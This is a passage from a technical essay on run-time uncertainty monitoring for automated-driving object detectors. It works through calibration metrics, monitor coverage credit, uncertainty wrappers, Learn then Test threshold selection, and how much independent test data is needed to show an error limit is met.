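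The claim that the monitor slows or stops the vehicle when perception degrades requires the estimate to rise, the vehicle to react in time, and the reaction to lower the risk. If the estimate stays low while the detector fails, the vehicle continues at full speed. If the monitor averages its estimate over one second to avoid false alarms, a vehicle at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres before it begins to brake. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that handing control to a driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. They also cite work in which simulation exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed. Evidence for this claim therefore has to come from tests of the complete vehicle, or a simulation of it, in conditions that degrade the detector.

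The strongest claim is that the planner can rely on the uncertainty estimate as a probability. Suppose the planner passes a parked van at 40 km/h whenever the estimated probability that someone is standing in front of it is below 1 in 1,000. If the true probability is 1 in 100, the vehicle takes ten times the intended risk, and no threshold prevents this. Developers need evidence that the probabilities are right in every condition in which the planner uses them, especially when they are low, because a test set contains few errors in that range.

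Aravantinos and Schlicht explain why such evidence is hard to get. Statisticians estimate a probability by repeating an experiment, but a network that processes the same frame again returns the same output. There is also no true uncertainty in a recording to compare against. They suggest that annotators could mark an interval around each edge of a box, which would help check uncertainty about position but not the uncertainty that comes from gaps in the training data.

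Probabilities are also hard to combine across frames, because the errors may share a cause. If each of ten frames has a 10% chance of error, a planner that treats them as independent calculates a 1 in 10 billion chance that all ten are wrong. If the same wet reflection would cause the error in every frame, the chance is still about 1 in 10. Developers who only need the vehicle to slow down in fog should therefore avoid claiming a probability, because they would have to prove much more for no benefit.

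### What the vehicle does with the number

Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, describe four ways to place a component between perception and the software that makes decisions. Their example is a vehicle that follows another at a short distance. The safe gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance. When the tyres set the limit, the leader's braking distance is

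*v*² / (2 × *μ* × *g*),

where *v* is its speed, *μ* the friction between tyre and road, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At 72 km/h the leader needs about 25.5 metres if *μ* is 0.8 and 18.5 metres if *μ* is 1.1. A follower that always assumes the highest possible friction therefore keeps a gap 7 metres longer than it needs on a road where *μ* is 0.8. A learned model can estimate the actual friction, but if its estimate is too low, the follower drives too close.

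Groß and colleagues simulated pairs of vehicles at 60 to 80 km/h in varying weather, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. Their four patterns differ in whether the component receives one uncertainty value or a distribution, and in whether the acceptable uncertainty is fixed.

| Method | How it chooses the friction value | Average safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Always assumes the highest possible friction. | 14.7 m |
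| Allowance set at design time | Adds the same allowance in all conditions. | 13.7 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | Uses the estimate if its uncertainty is within a fixed limit, and otherwise the worst case. | 12.6 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | Does the same, with a limit that depends on the situation. | 12.3 m |
| Safety margin selector | Reads the whole distribution and picks a value cautious enough for a fixed limit. | 10.6 m |
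| Adaptive safety margin selector | Does the same, with a limit that depends on the situation. | 10.4 m |

The best pattern shortened the gap by about 29%, but by only about 13% with a human-like reaction time of 0.8 seconds, because the reaction distance dominates. The adaptive patterns accepted an uncertainty of 1 in 100,000 while a driver was supervising and 1 in 1,000,000 otherwise. Groß and colleagues note that ISO 26262 limits such adaptation. Developers must not divide driving so finely that each situation appears to deserve a lower safety integrity level, the grade that determines how rigorous their work has to be.

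The simulation measures how much road space a good uncertainty estimate saves. It does not test whether the estimate is good, because the simulated model computes its uncertainty from the same distribution that describes the friction. This makes the estimate correct by construction. A real estimate would need separate evidence that it is correct.

Object detection lacks the harmless default that makes the friction example easy. Assuming the highest possible friction is always safe and adds only a few metres of distance. When a supervisor doubts a pedestrian detection, defaulting to "no pedestrian" is dangerous, so it should keep the box and slow the vehicle. On a stretch of road with no boxes, the cautious default would be to assume a pedestrian everywhere, and the vehicle could never move. The patterns therefore suit a claim about slowing down better than one about removing detections.

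The safety margin selector does apply to the position of a box. If the near edge of a car is estimated to be 18 metres away, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the planner should assume 16.3 metres to keep the chance of overestimating the distance to 1 in 100,000. That figure depends on errors of more than four standard deviations, which are so rare that hardly any test set contains them.

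A vehicle has many uncertain inputs, so developers have to divide the acceptable uncertainty among them or combine the uncertainties before applying a limit. Groß and colleagues leave open how to treat dependence between estimates at successive moments and between different learned components, and both kinds of dependence arise with a detector and a monitor.

### Uncertainty wrappers

A supervisor with a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense only if the uncertainty it uses is well defined. Groß and colleagues define certainty as a lower bound on the probability that an output is correct. Developers can justify this bound at a stated confidence level, and uncertainty is one minus the bound. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a German institute for software engineering, developed the uncertainty wrapper to provide such a number from outside the network, without changing it.

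The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Engineers sort test cases into groups by factors that affect the detector, such as rain, darkness and distance, and count the errors in each group. At run time, the wrapper determines which group the current case belongs to and reports that group's bound. Suppose the detector made no errors in 300 independent cases of pedestrians at dusk within 30 metres. The wrapper does not report an uncertainty of zero. Solving

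(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

gives an error rate *p* of about 1%, which is the uncertainty that the wrapper reports at the 95% confidence level. With only 30 error-free cases it would report nearly 10%. A group with little data thus receives a high uncertainty automatically, and an assessor's doubt about thin evidence becomes part of the number that the vehicle uses. The cost is the amount of data. To reach 1 in 100,000, the limit in the platooning example, a group would need about 300,000 independent cases without an error.

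According to *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2023), the wrapper divides uncertainty into three components: model performance, input quality, and scope compliance, which concerns whether the model is working in the conditions its developers intended. A cautious way to combine them is to count every out-of-scope input as an error. If the uncertainty bound within scope is 1% and the chance of being out of scope is 5%, the total uncertainty is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%.

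The bound holds only if the groups capture what makes the detector fail. If the engineers leave out low-sun glare as a factor, a frame full of glare gets the bound for an ordinary clear day. The wrapper also needs a reliable signal for each factor, because a faulty rain sensor can place a wet frame in a dry group.

### Checking whether the input is in scope

SafeML is a family of methods that compare recent inputs with the training data. For some measured quantity, such as brightness or an activation inside the network, engineers plot the share of training samples that lie below each value. At run time, the monitor plots the same curve for a batch of inputs. One measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. If 30% of the training frames but 75% of the recent ones lie below a certain brightness, the distance is at least 0.45. When the distance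 exceeds a threshold, the vehicle stops relying on the model.

Farhad and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no result with a continuous value, the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate. They mix correctly handled images with growing shares of corrupted ones, record the distance and the model's accuracy for each mixture, and fit a curve through the results. At run time, the curve converts a distance into an expected error rate. Developers can then choose a stricter limit near a school than on an open road. The conversion is accurate only to the extent that the artificial corruptions resemble the changes the vehicle encounters.

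Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* reports a method that separated German traffic signs from photographs of house numbers almost perfectly. The method gave ten batches of traffic signs values from 0 to 0.11 and ten batches of house numbers values from 0.88 to 1. Another test used a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Batches from COCO had values up to 0.15, while batches from Cityscapes, which consists of street scenes filmed from a car, had values of 0.43 to 0.47. These values show that the street scenes differ from everyday photographs, but not whether the detector missed more people in them, which a safety case would need to establish.

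Needing a batch of samples also limits how fast such a check can react. On simulated driving data, Farhad and colleagues estimated that a trustworthy decision takes 120 to 140 samples, depending on the calculation method. At ten frames a second, 140 frames take 14 seconds, in which a vehicle at 50 km/h covers nearly 200 metres. Successive frames show much the same scene, so the monitor would need longer to collect 140 independent samples. A distance check can therefore detect a lasting change, such as a new city or a persistent fog bank, but not a single strange object in the lane.

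### How much credit the monitor earns

Developers who add a monitor to meet a performance target want to know how much it reduces the error rate. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 encounters with other road users, and the monitor catches 90% of those errors. If the vehicle responds safely each time, errors remain in

1/1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 1/10,000

encounters. This tenfold reduction is the monitor's credit. It assumes that the errors on the road resemble those in the test, where the monitor caught 90%.

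Now suppose half of all errors on the road occur in fog, where the monitor catches only 20%, while it still catches 90% of the rest. The remaining error rate is

1/1,000 × (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 4.5/10,000.

The monitor now removes 55% of the errors instead of 90%, although neither its code nor its threshold has changed. Suppose fog accounts for 5% of encounters and the detector errs in 1 of 100 encounters in fog. After the monitor acts, 8 in 1,000 encounters in fog still go wrong, about 150 times the remaining rate in clear weather. People who drive in fog bear nearly all of the remaining risk.

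Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a way to keep such differences visible. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and keep a separate count of successes and failures for each. Weighting the situations by how often they occur then gives an overall figure. If the vehicle is only 70% sure that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. Each situation also has a measure of doubt, which with two possible outcomes is usually

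*u* = 2 / (*n* + 2)

after *n* observations. Eight encounters in fog leave a doubt of 0.2, and 1,998 leave 0.001.

Herd and colleagues applied the method to a current object detector and compared it with a single failure rate for all conditions. They report that the single rate hid local weaknesses and gaps in the data. The method still assumes that the failure rate within each situation is roughly constant, so light mist and dense fog should be counted separately.

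Objects without a box set a floor that no threshold can lower. If 30% of the detector's dangerous errors are objects with no box, a monitor that scores finished boxes leaves 3 in 10,000 encounters to go wrong even if it catches every other error. Such a monitor can reach 90% in a test only if the engineers left most of the missed objects out of the count. If it catches 90% of the errors that have a box in clear weather and 20% in fog, and half of those errors occur in fog, the total is

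1/1,000 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45) ≈ 6.2/10,000,

about six times what the first calculation promised. A frame-level error predictor could in principle catch some of the missed objects, but it would need its own coverage figures for them.

An assessor should therefore ask which errors the engineers counted when they measured coverage, and how those errors were distributed across weather, distance and type. The answers often matter more than whether the coverage is 90% or 95%.

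### Why the detector and the monitor fail together

The calculation uses the monitor's performance on the detector's actual errors. A monitor may look much better on artificial errors, such as correct boxes shifted sideways, because whatever causes a real error can also mislead the monitor.

Training data is the most common link between the detector and the monitor because, as Farhad and colleagues remark, a model's own confidence output picks up the noise and biases of the data it was trained on. If annotators routinely missed pedestrians beyond 60 metres, the detector learns to classify such shapes as background with high confidence. A separate monitor trained on the same labels learns the same error.

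Shared features are a second link between the monitor and the detector. Many monitors read the detector's internal activations because this takes little extra computation and the activations contain a lot of information. But if the early layers turn a child in a dark coat into the same pattern as the hedge behind her, no later component can tell them apart. Shared sensors are another common cause, since dirt on a camera lens spoils the input of every component that uses that camera.

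Suppose a tenth of the detector's errors come from causes that also keep the monitor from reacting. The monitor will then miss at least one of the 10 errors in 10,000 encounters, however well it handles the others. More training on the same recordings will hardly change that.

A separate monitor is not automatically better. Ferreira and colleagues distinguish monitors that are part of the model from external ones, which a safety team can develop on its own. Some external monitors use only the input image, which they note makes it hard to predict the detector's errors. Two networks trained on the same images may also learn different features, so the detector may have difficulty with an image that the monitor classes as normal. Developers have to balance the risk that a monitor close to the detector shares its blind spots against the risk that a more distant one does not recognise what the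 detector finds difficult. In the safety case, they should list what the two components have in common, including the sensor, recordings, labels and layers, and then measure coverage on errors that stem from each.

### The dispute over unfamiliar input

Advocates of run-time uncertainty often hope that it will alert the vehicle to things nobody anticipated in development. Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) tested this on image classifiers in *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, using several of the best methods then available. The methods detected some unfamiliar images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but Schwaiger and colleagues concluded that uncertainty alone was not sufficient to detect such inputs. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits*, gave a theoretical explanation for such failures in classifiers that use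 ReLU, a very common activation function.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and argue that better versions of these methods will not solve the problem. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits the image, and training on known classes gives the network no reason to learn whether any of them fits. To show this, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then presented dogs, which overlapped heavily with the cats in the network's features. A standard distance measure separated dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

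Li and colleagues also gave a simple classifier examples of familiar and unfamiliar features, an advantage that no real monitor has. It still could not separate the difficult cases cleanly, so no method that uses those features can remove all of the error. They say that neither ensembles nor larger models remove the underlying mismatch. Fraunhofer IESE's version of the distance check also uses features from a late layer, so it is open to the same objection. Pooling many inputs helps it detect small differences, but only if the features contain them.

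These experiments concern classifiers, which must assign a label to every image. An object detector can also treat an unfamiliar object as background and report nothing, which adds to the errors that a monitor cannot catch if it checks only the detector's output boxes.

Ferreira and colleagues defend monitoring by arguing that developers should judge a monitor by whether it catches actual errors, not by whether it detects unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues' argument does not rule out this kind of monitoring, but the evidence is mixed even on this more modest goal. Ferreira and colleagues report that methods based on softmax scores, which look promising on unfamiliar input, appear to do worse at finding actual errors. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found unsatisfactory results for several monitors that had done well in their original papers.

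Recent work in favour of run-time uncertainty is also cautious, and none of the three examples here treats the model's own estimate as sufficient. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a camera-based aircraft landing system and proposes using the predicted uncertainty to decide when the system is available. It also warns that the estimates will be inaccurate outside normal conditions, where the network could misguide the aircraft with high confidence. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) feeds a model's uncertainty into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, together with evidence about the completeness of the data and the ODD. Herd and colleagues rely on counted outcomes in each situation instead of the detector's own uncertainty estimate.

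The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a monitor will recognise whatever the developers failed to foresee. It is much weaker against the claim that the monitor catches a stated share of errors in rain, if the developers have tested it on the detector's errors in many separate rainy recordings. For objects outside the detector's class list, developers should enter a coverage of zero in the credit calculation unless tests support a higher figure. If such objects account for 5% of the detector's errors, they set a floor of 0.5 uncaught errors in 10,000 encounters, which some other part of the vehicle has to handle.

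## Measuring calibration and working out how much data it takes

Each of the four claims needs a suitable measurement. For object detectors, researchers most often report the detection expected calibration error, which *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection* (2023) describes as the "go-to" metric. This error is directly relevant to only one of the claims, that the planner can rely on the estimate as a probability.

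### The formulas

A detector is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *p* between 0 and 1,

P(*m* = 1 | score = *p*) = *p*,

where *m* is 1 if a detection matches a labelled object and 0 if it does not. The left side is the share of correct detections among all those with score *p*.

Few detections have exactly the same score, so engineers sort them into bins, for example ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin *b* they compare the average score, conf(*b*), with the share of correct detections, prec(*b*). The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin:

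ECE = Σ (*N*(*b*) / *N*) × |prec(*b*) − conf(*b*)|.

Here *N*(*b*) is the number of detections in the bin and *N* the total. Suppose half of the detections have scores around 0.95 and are correct 90% of the time, while the other half have scores around 0.65 and are correct 70% of the time. Both gaps are 0.05, so the error is also 0.05, even though the detector is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. *Uncertainty consistency (calibration)*, from the documentation of Thetis, a tool for testing AI models, also gives the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

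The original formula for classifiers uses accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right. A detector is also right whenever it reports nothing on an empty patch of road, but nobody can count those decisions, a problem Lane (2025) raises in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, therefore replaced accuracy with precision, the share of reported detections that are correct. They could not use recall, the share of real objects found, because a missed object has no score to calibrate.

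### A calibrated detector that is wrong 50 times

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 pedestrians and the detector reports 950 boxes.

| Score | Boxes | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 15 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 80% |
| All | 950 | 900 | 50 | 94.7% |

The score equals the share of correct boxes in every row, so the calibration error is zero, yet 50 of the 950 boxes are wrong. If a monitor rejects every box with a score below 0.9, 800 boxes remain, of which 20 are wrong. The error among accepted boxes falls from 5.3% to 2.5%, but the monitor also rejects 120 correct boxes, so retention is 780 out of 900, or 87%. No threshold brings the error below 1%, because even the highest-scoring boxes are wrong 1% of the time. The pedestrians without a correct box affect none of these figures.

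A real test would not give exactly zero. With 150 independent boxes and a true precision of 80%, the measured precision typically varies by about three percentage points from one test to the next. A calibration error of 0.02 may therefore be noise or a real defect, and an assessor cannot tell which unless the report also gives the number of boxes in each bin.

### How matching changes the result

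Whether a detection is correct depends on the rule that matches it to a labelled object. Most rules use the intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. Changing the rule changes *m* in the definition of calibration and prec(*b*) in the error, even though the detector and its scores stay the same.

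Suppose the engineers in the example raise the required overlap from 0.5 to 0.7, and 30 of the correct boxes scored 0.95 no longer qualify. Precision in that row drops from 95% to 85%, the total number of wrong boxes rises from 50 to 80, and the calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.03. No matching rule is neutral, and benchmarks use different ones. The benchmark for KITTI, a German driving dataset, requires an overlap of 0.7 for cars, while nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, matches boxes by the distance between their centres. Patel and Jung used an overlap of 0.5 on both.

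The same position error reduces overlap more for small boxes. If a box 100 pixels wide is 4 pixels too far to the left, its overlap is 0.92. A box 10 pixels wide with the same offset has an overlap of 0.43 and counts as wrong, so distant pedestrians can look badly calibrated because they cover few pixels. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on tiny people in infrared drone images, treats this as a failure of the overlap measure itself and proposes a different one. Overlap also falls faster in three dimensions. A box that is off by a tenth of its size along each axis has an overlap of 0.68 in a flat image but 0.57 in three dimensions. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) cites this sharper drop as a reason a calibration method designed for images worked poorly on three-dimensional detectors.

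A yes-or-no rule also treats a box that barely qualifies the same as a perfect one. The localisation-aware calibration error instead multiplies the precision in each bin by the average overlap of the correct boxes, so a detector gets a low error only if its confidence also reflects how well the boxes fit. If the correct boxes in the example overlap their pedestrians by 0.8 on average, this measure gives 0.19 where the ordinary one gave zero. Both figures are correct, so anyone writing a safety case has to name the measure and explain why it suits the claim.

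When a detector predicts a spread for an object's position, engineers can check that spread separately. Thetis uses the rule that a 90% interval, for example, should contain the true value for 90% of objects.

The measured error also depends on which detections are included. Lane notes that detectors produce many boxes with scores near zero, which can dominate the average. Suppose 950 boxes have a gap of 0.10, and the engineers lower the reporting threshold so that 9,050 more boxes appear, all with scores near zero and almost all wrong. The added boxes are well calibrated, so the error drops to about 0.01 even though the original 950 have not improved. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues criticised earlier comparisons for this kind of mismatch between sets of detections. Under their stricter procedure, a simple correction fitted after training beat a detector trained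 specifically for calibration by more than seven percentage points.

Duplicate removal also changes the scores that reach the monitor. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing significantly influences calibration, so engineers should measure calibration on the detections the monitor receives.

### What the average hides

Suppose a detector gives 10,000 boxes a score of 0.9, and 9,000 of them are correct, so the overall calibration error is zero. Of these boxes, 9,500 are cars, with 8,650 (91%) correct, and 500 are cyclists, with 350 (70%) correct. Cars are so common that their one-point error cancels the 20-point error for cyclists. Calculating the error for each class and averaging the two gives just over 0.10.

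Averaging over distance can hide errors in the same way. If pedestrian detections with a score of 0.9 are correct 97% of the time within 30 metres and 83% of the time beyond that, and the test contains equal numbers of each, the average is again 90%, matching the score. The cautious scores nearby don't help a planner that slows down too late for distant pedestrians.

Küppers and colleagues found such a pattern on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, where the calibration error of a widely used detector rose towards the edges of the image. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb often first appears there. A correction based only on the score lowers the average error without removing this pattern, so they fitted corrections that also use the position and size of the box. *Beyond Classification* (2023) broke the error down by object size and found that two detectors with the same accuracy on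 medium-sized objects were not equally well calibrated on them.

Breaking the error down takes more data. Five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height make 3,125 bins. Putting eight detections in each would take 25,000 detections even if they were spread evenly, which they never are. Küppers and colleagues ignored bins with fewer than eight detections. As Lane objects, this discards much of the data and biases the result. The discarded bins are also where unusual objects end up. A developer is therefore better off naming a few divisions in advance, such as class, distance and lighting, because each corresponds to a way someone could get hurt.

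### Matching the measure to the claim

Two other measures describe how useful an estimate is to a monitor. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the estimate separates correct from wrong detections. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

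In the pedestrian example there are 900 × 50 = 45,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong box. The correct box has the higher score in 30,825 of them, and 10,350 are ties, so

AUROC = (30,825 + 10,350 / 2) / 45,000 = 0.80.

Halving every score leaves the order of the boxes and the AUROC unchanged, but raises the calibration error from 0 to about 0.47. A detector that gives every box the same score has an AUROC of 0.5, however well calibrated it is.

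AUROC also does not depend on how common wrong detections are. Suppose that on another road the detector produces ten times as many wrong boxes, 500 instead of 50, with their scores distributed as before. The AUROC is still 0.80, but 200 of the 980 boxes accepted at a threshold of 0.9 are now wrong, an error rate of 20% instead of 2.5%. Patel and Jung found a smaller effect of this kind in rain.

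The third measure is the error remaining at a chosen threshold, reported together with retention. For a performance target this is usually the false acceptance proportion, which averages the error over frames instead of pooling all boxes. If one frame has one accepted box, which is wrong, and another has nine, all correct, the pooled error is 10% but the average over frames is 50%.

| Measure | Value in the example | Claim it can support |
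|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | The planner can rely on the estimate as a probability, provided the error is small in each condition and at the probabilities the planner uses. |
| AUROC | 0.80 | The estimate helped engineers find weak spots, because uncertain detections were wrong more often than others. |
| Error left at a threshold, with retention | 2.5% and 87% | The monitor removes wrong detections. |

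None of the three is enough to support the claim that the monitor slows or stops the vehicle when perception degrades. The closest equivalent is the share of dangerous frames in which the monitor stays below its threshold, which is again an error at a chosen threshold. Developers would still have to test whether the vehicle responds in time.

Retention should be reported with the error because a monitor can meet an error limit by accepting almost no detections. Patel and Jung count a frame with no accepted detections as having no error. If fewer than 1% of frames contain an accepted detection, the monitor meets a 1% limit even when every detection it accepts is wrong.

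### Choosing a threshold with Learn then Test

In the example, an engineer could look for the loosest threshold whose measured error is within the limit. If the limit is 3%, a threshold of 0.95 meets it on these recordings, because only 2.5% of boxes scoring at least 0.95 were wrong. But the engineer chose the threshold because it did well on these same recordings, so part of its success may be luck.

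Statistical tests of calibration assume that the model is calibrated and look for evidence against it, whereas a safety case needs to assume that the model is miscalibrated until the evidence shows otherwise. With little data almost every detector passes these tests, and Lane notes that with enough data every real detector fails.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for choosing thresholds that keep the error within a set limit. Engineers first fix the limit *α*, an accepted probability *δ* of passing a threshold whose true error exceeds it, a list of candidate thresholds and the order in which to test them. For each candidate, they start by assuming that the true error exceeds *α*. They then calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing results at least as good as the measured ones if the true error were only just above the limit. The candidate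 passes if its p-value is at most *δ*.

When each box is either right or wrong, the p-value is the binomial probability of at most the observed number of errors if each box is wrong with probability *α*. The results below are for the pedestrian example with a limit of 3% and *δ* of 5%, starting with the strictest threshold.

| Accepted scores | Wrong boxes | Measured error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
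| 0.99 and above | 5 of 500 | 1.0% | 0.0025 | Pass |
| 0.95 and above | 20 of 800 | 2.5% | 0.24 | Fail, so stop |
| 0.80 and above | 50 of 950 | 5.3% | – | Not tested |

The engineers have to use a threshold of 0.99, although it lowers retention to 55%. At 0.95, the measured error of 2.5% is below the 3% limit, but a detector with a true error of 3% would do at least as well in about one test in four. With five times as many boxes in the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.03 and the 0.95 threshold would pass. More data would therefore let the monitor discard fewer correct detections on the road.

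The stopping rule keeps the probability of choosing a bad threshold to at most *δ*, however long the list is. Suppose the fortieth candidate is the first whose true error exceeds the limit. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it passes that candidate, which happens with probability at most *δ*. Later candidates add no risk, because the procedure must pass the fortieth to reach them. Without a fixed order, the engineers could use the Bonferroni correction, which divides *δ* by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each would need a p-value of at most 0.0005, and even the threshold of 0.99 would fail. Any order is valid, but the engineers must choose it before they see the calibration data.

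False acceptance proportions are not simply right or wrong, because a frame with one wrong box among five accepted has a value of 0.2. For such values Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value. With *n* frames and an average error *R* below *α*, it is the smaller of

exp(−*n* × *h*) and *e* × P(Bin(*n*, *α*) ≤ ⌈*nR*⌉),

where *h* = *R* ln(*R*/*α*) + (1 − *R*) ln((1 − *R*)/(1 − *α*)), Bin is a binomial count, and ⌈*nR*⌉ is *nR* rounded up. It works for any distribution of values between 0 and 1, and it demands somewhat more data than the simple binomial calculation in return.

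The procedure guarantees that the true error at the selected threshold is at most *α* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If many teams each collected their own calibration data and followed the procedure with *δ* at 5%, at most about one in twenty would select a threshold with a true error above *α*. The guarantee holds even for a poor detector, but the procedure will then either select a threshold that rejects nearly everything or select none at all. The guarantee covers only the average error, not the error on a particular frame or kind of object.

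It also assumes that the calibration data are independent draws from one distribution, and that the monitor later meets data from the same distribution. The calculation cannot test either assumption. The guarantee for a threshold selected in dry weather does not extend to rain, and a thousand frames of the same junction provide fewer than a thousand independent draws.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to control several errors at once, by giving each candidate the largest of its p-values. A developer could use this single procedure to keep wrong detections below one limit and retention above another. In their experiments, they allow one image classifier an error of 15% and require only that an object detector find half the objects on average. In another experiment, with 8,000 calibration images, they hold two errors to 5% and 1%.

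Conformal prediction, which belongs to the same family, turns a model's output into a set or interval that contains the true answer with a chosen probability. For example, engineers could measure the error in distance for 999 labelled cars, sort the errors by size and take the 900th. If it is 0.7 metres, an interval of 0.7 metres on either side of the estimate contains the true distance of the next car with a probability of at least 90%. That probability is an average over possible calibration sets. Learn then Test instead limits the chance that the set the engineers collected leads to a bad threshold, which is easier to defend in a safety case that rests on one set of recordings. Both approaches need calibration data that resemble conditions on the road. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) includes instructions for Learn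 then Test. Earlier methods for limiting other kinds of error also required the error to move in one direction as the threshold changes. Learn then Test does not require this, which matters because the false acceptance proportion rises when a change in threshold rejects a correct box but keeps a wrong one.

### The least data that can show a limit is met

Engineers can calculate the minimum amount of data before they record anything. The most favourable result is a test without a single failure. As with the uncertainty wrapper's error-free cases, if each of *n* independent units fails with a probability just above the limit *α*, the probability that none of them fails is about

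(1 − *α*)ⁿ.

For the test to be convincing, this must be no greater than the accepted error probability *δ*. Taking logarithms of (1 − *α*)ⁿ ≤ *δ* gives *n* ln(1 − *α*) ≤ ln *δ*. Since ln(1 − *α*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln *δ* / ln(1 − *α*).

For a limit of 1% and an error probability of 5%, this is 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 units. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value gives the same figure because it reduces to (1 − *α*)ⁿ when the average error is zero. At an error probability of 5%, the number of units needed is roughly 3/*α*.

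Patel and Jung allow a 5% chance of error when selecting a threshold. When they test it on separate data, they allow 2.5% for wrongly declaring that the monitor meets the limit and 2.5% for wrongly declaring that it breaks it. With a limit of 1%, selection takes 299 units and testing takes 368, or 667 in total for each condition.

One failure raises the requirement considerably. The probability of at most one failure among *n* units is

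(1 − *α*)ⁿ + *nα*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹,

and for a limit of 1% it does not fall to 5% until *n* is 473. A single failure therefore costs 174 more units, an increase of 58%.

| Limit | Error probability | Units needed with no failure | Units needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 473 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 368 | 555 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 3,688 | 5,570 |

These figures assume that each unit is either right or wrong. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value also covers units that are partly wrong. With it, one complete failure raises the required number of units from 299 to 573, rather than to 473, while a unit with one of its five accepted boxes wrong raises it only to 377.

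Engineers have to decide in advance how many failures they will tolerate. Suppose they plan for 299 units, see one failure and then record 174 more units in the hope of passing. A detector with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first attempt and a further 2.6% chance at the second. The error probability is therefore about 7.6%, although they would report 5%.

A stricter limit takes much more data than a stricter error probability. Reducing the limit tenfold takes ten times as many units, but halving the error probability adds less than a quarter. This helps when a safety case relies on several results at once, because, as Patel and Jung point out, developers then have to divide the error probability by the number of results. For ten conditions and an overall error probability of 5%, each condition gets 0.5%, and the minimum for a 1% limit rises from 299 to 528 units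 per condition.

### Why a frame is not a unit

The 299 units must be independent, because the derivation multiplied probabilities. Driving datasets contain many frames, but these are not all independent. The annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart, and Patel and Jung note that successive ones show the same objects from nearly the same position.

Suppose some feature of the scene causes a false car detection in every frame of 5% of recorded sequences, and the other sequences have no errors. The true error rate is then 5%. An engineer records ten sequences of 40 frames each. The probability that none contains the feature is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In that case the engineer has 400 frames without a failure, more than the required 299, and concludes that the error rate is below 1%. The procedure should reach such a false conclusion at most 5% of the time, but here it does so about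 60% of the time.

Statisticians describe partial dependence with a correlation *ρ* between frames of the same sequence. If *N* frames come from sequences of *k* frames each, they carry about as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 6,000 frames, 40 per sequence and a correlation of 0.5, this is 293, just short of the minimum for a 1% limit. If *ρ* is 1, only the 150 sequences count. Developers rarely know *ρ*, and for rare errors with a lasting cause, such as glare, it may be much higher than for ordinary ones. Patel and Jung therefore treat the recorded sequence as the unit unless the developer shows that frames are independent. They use one value per sequence, the average of its frames, which gives long and short sequences equal weight. This discards whatever the frames within a sequence add, so it can ask for more data than is strictly necessary.

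Patel and Jung support this choice by citing Table 11-2 of ISO/PAS 8800, which gives the example of nearly identical frames split between training and test data. That example concerns how developers divide their data, not how to count units in a statistical test. A developer can cite it for the principle that neighbouring frames are not independent, but the case for counting sequences rests on the probability argument.

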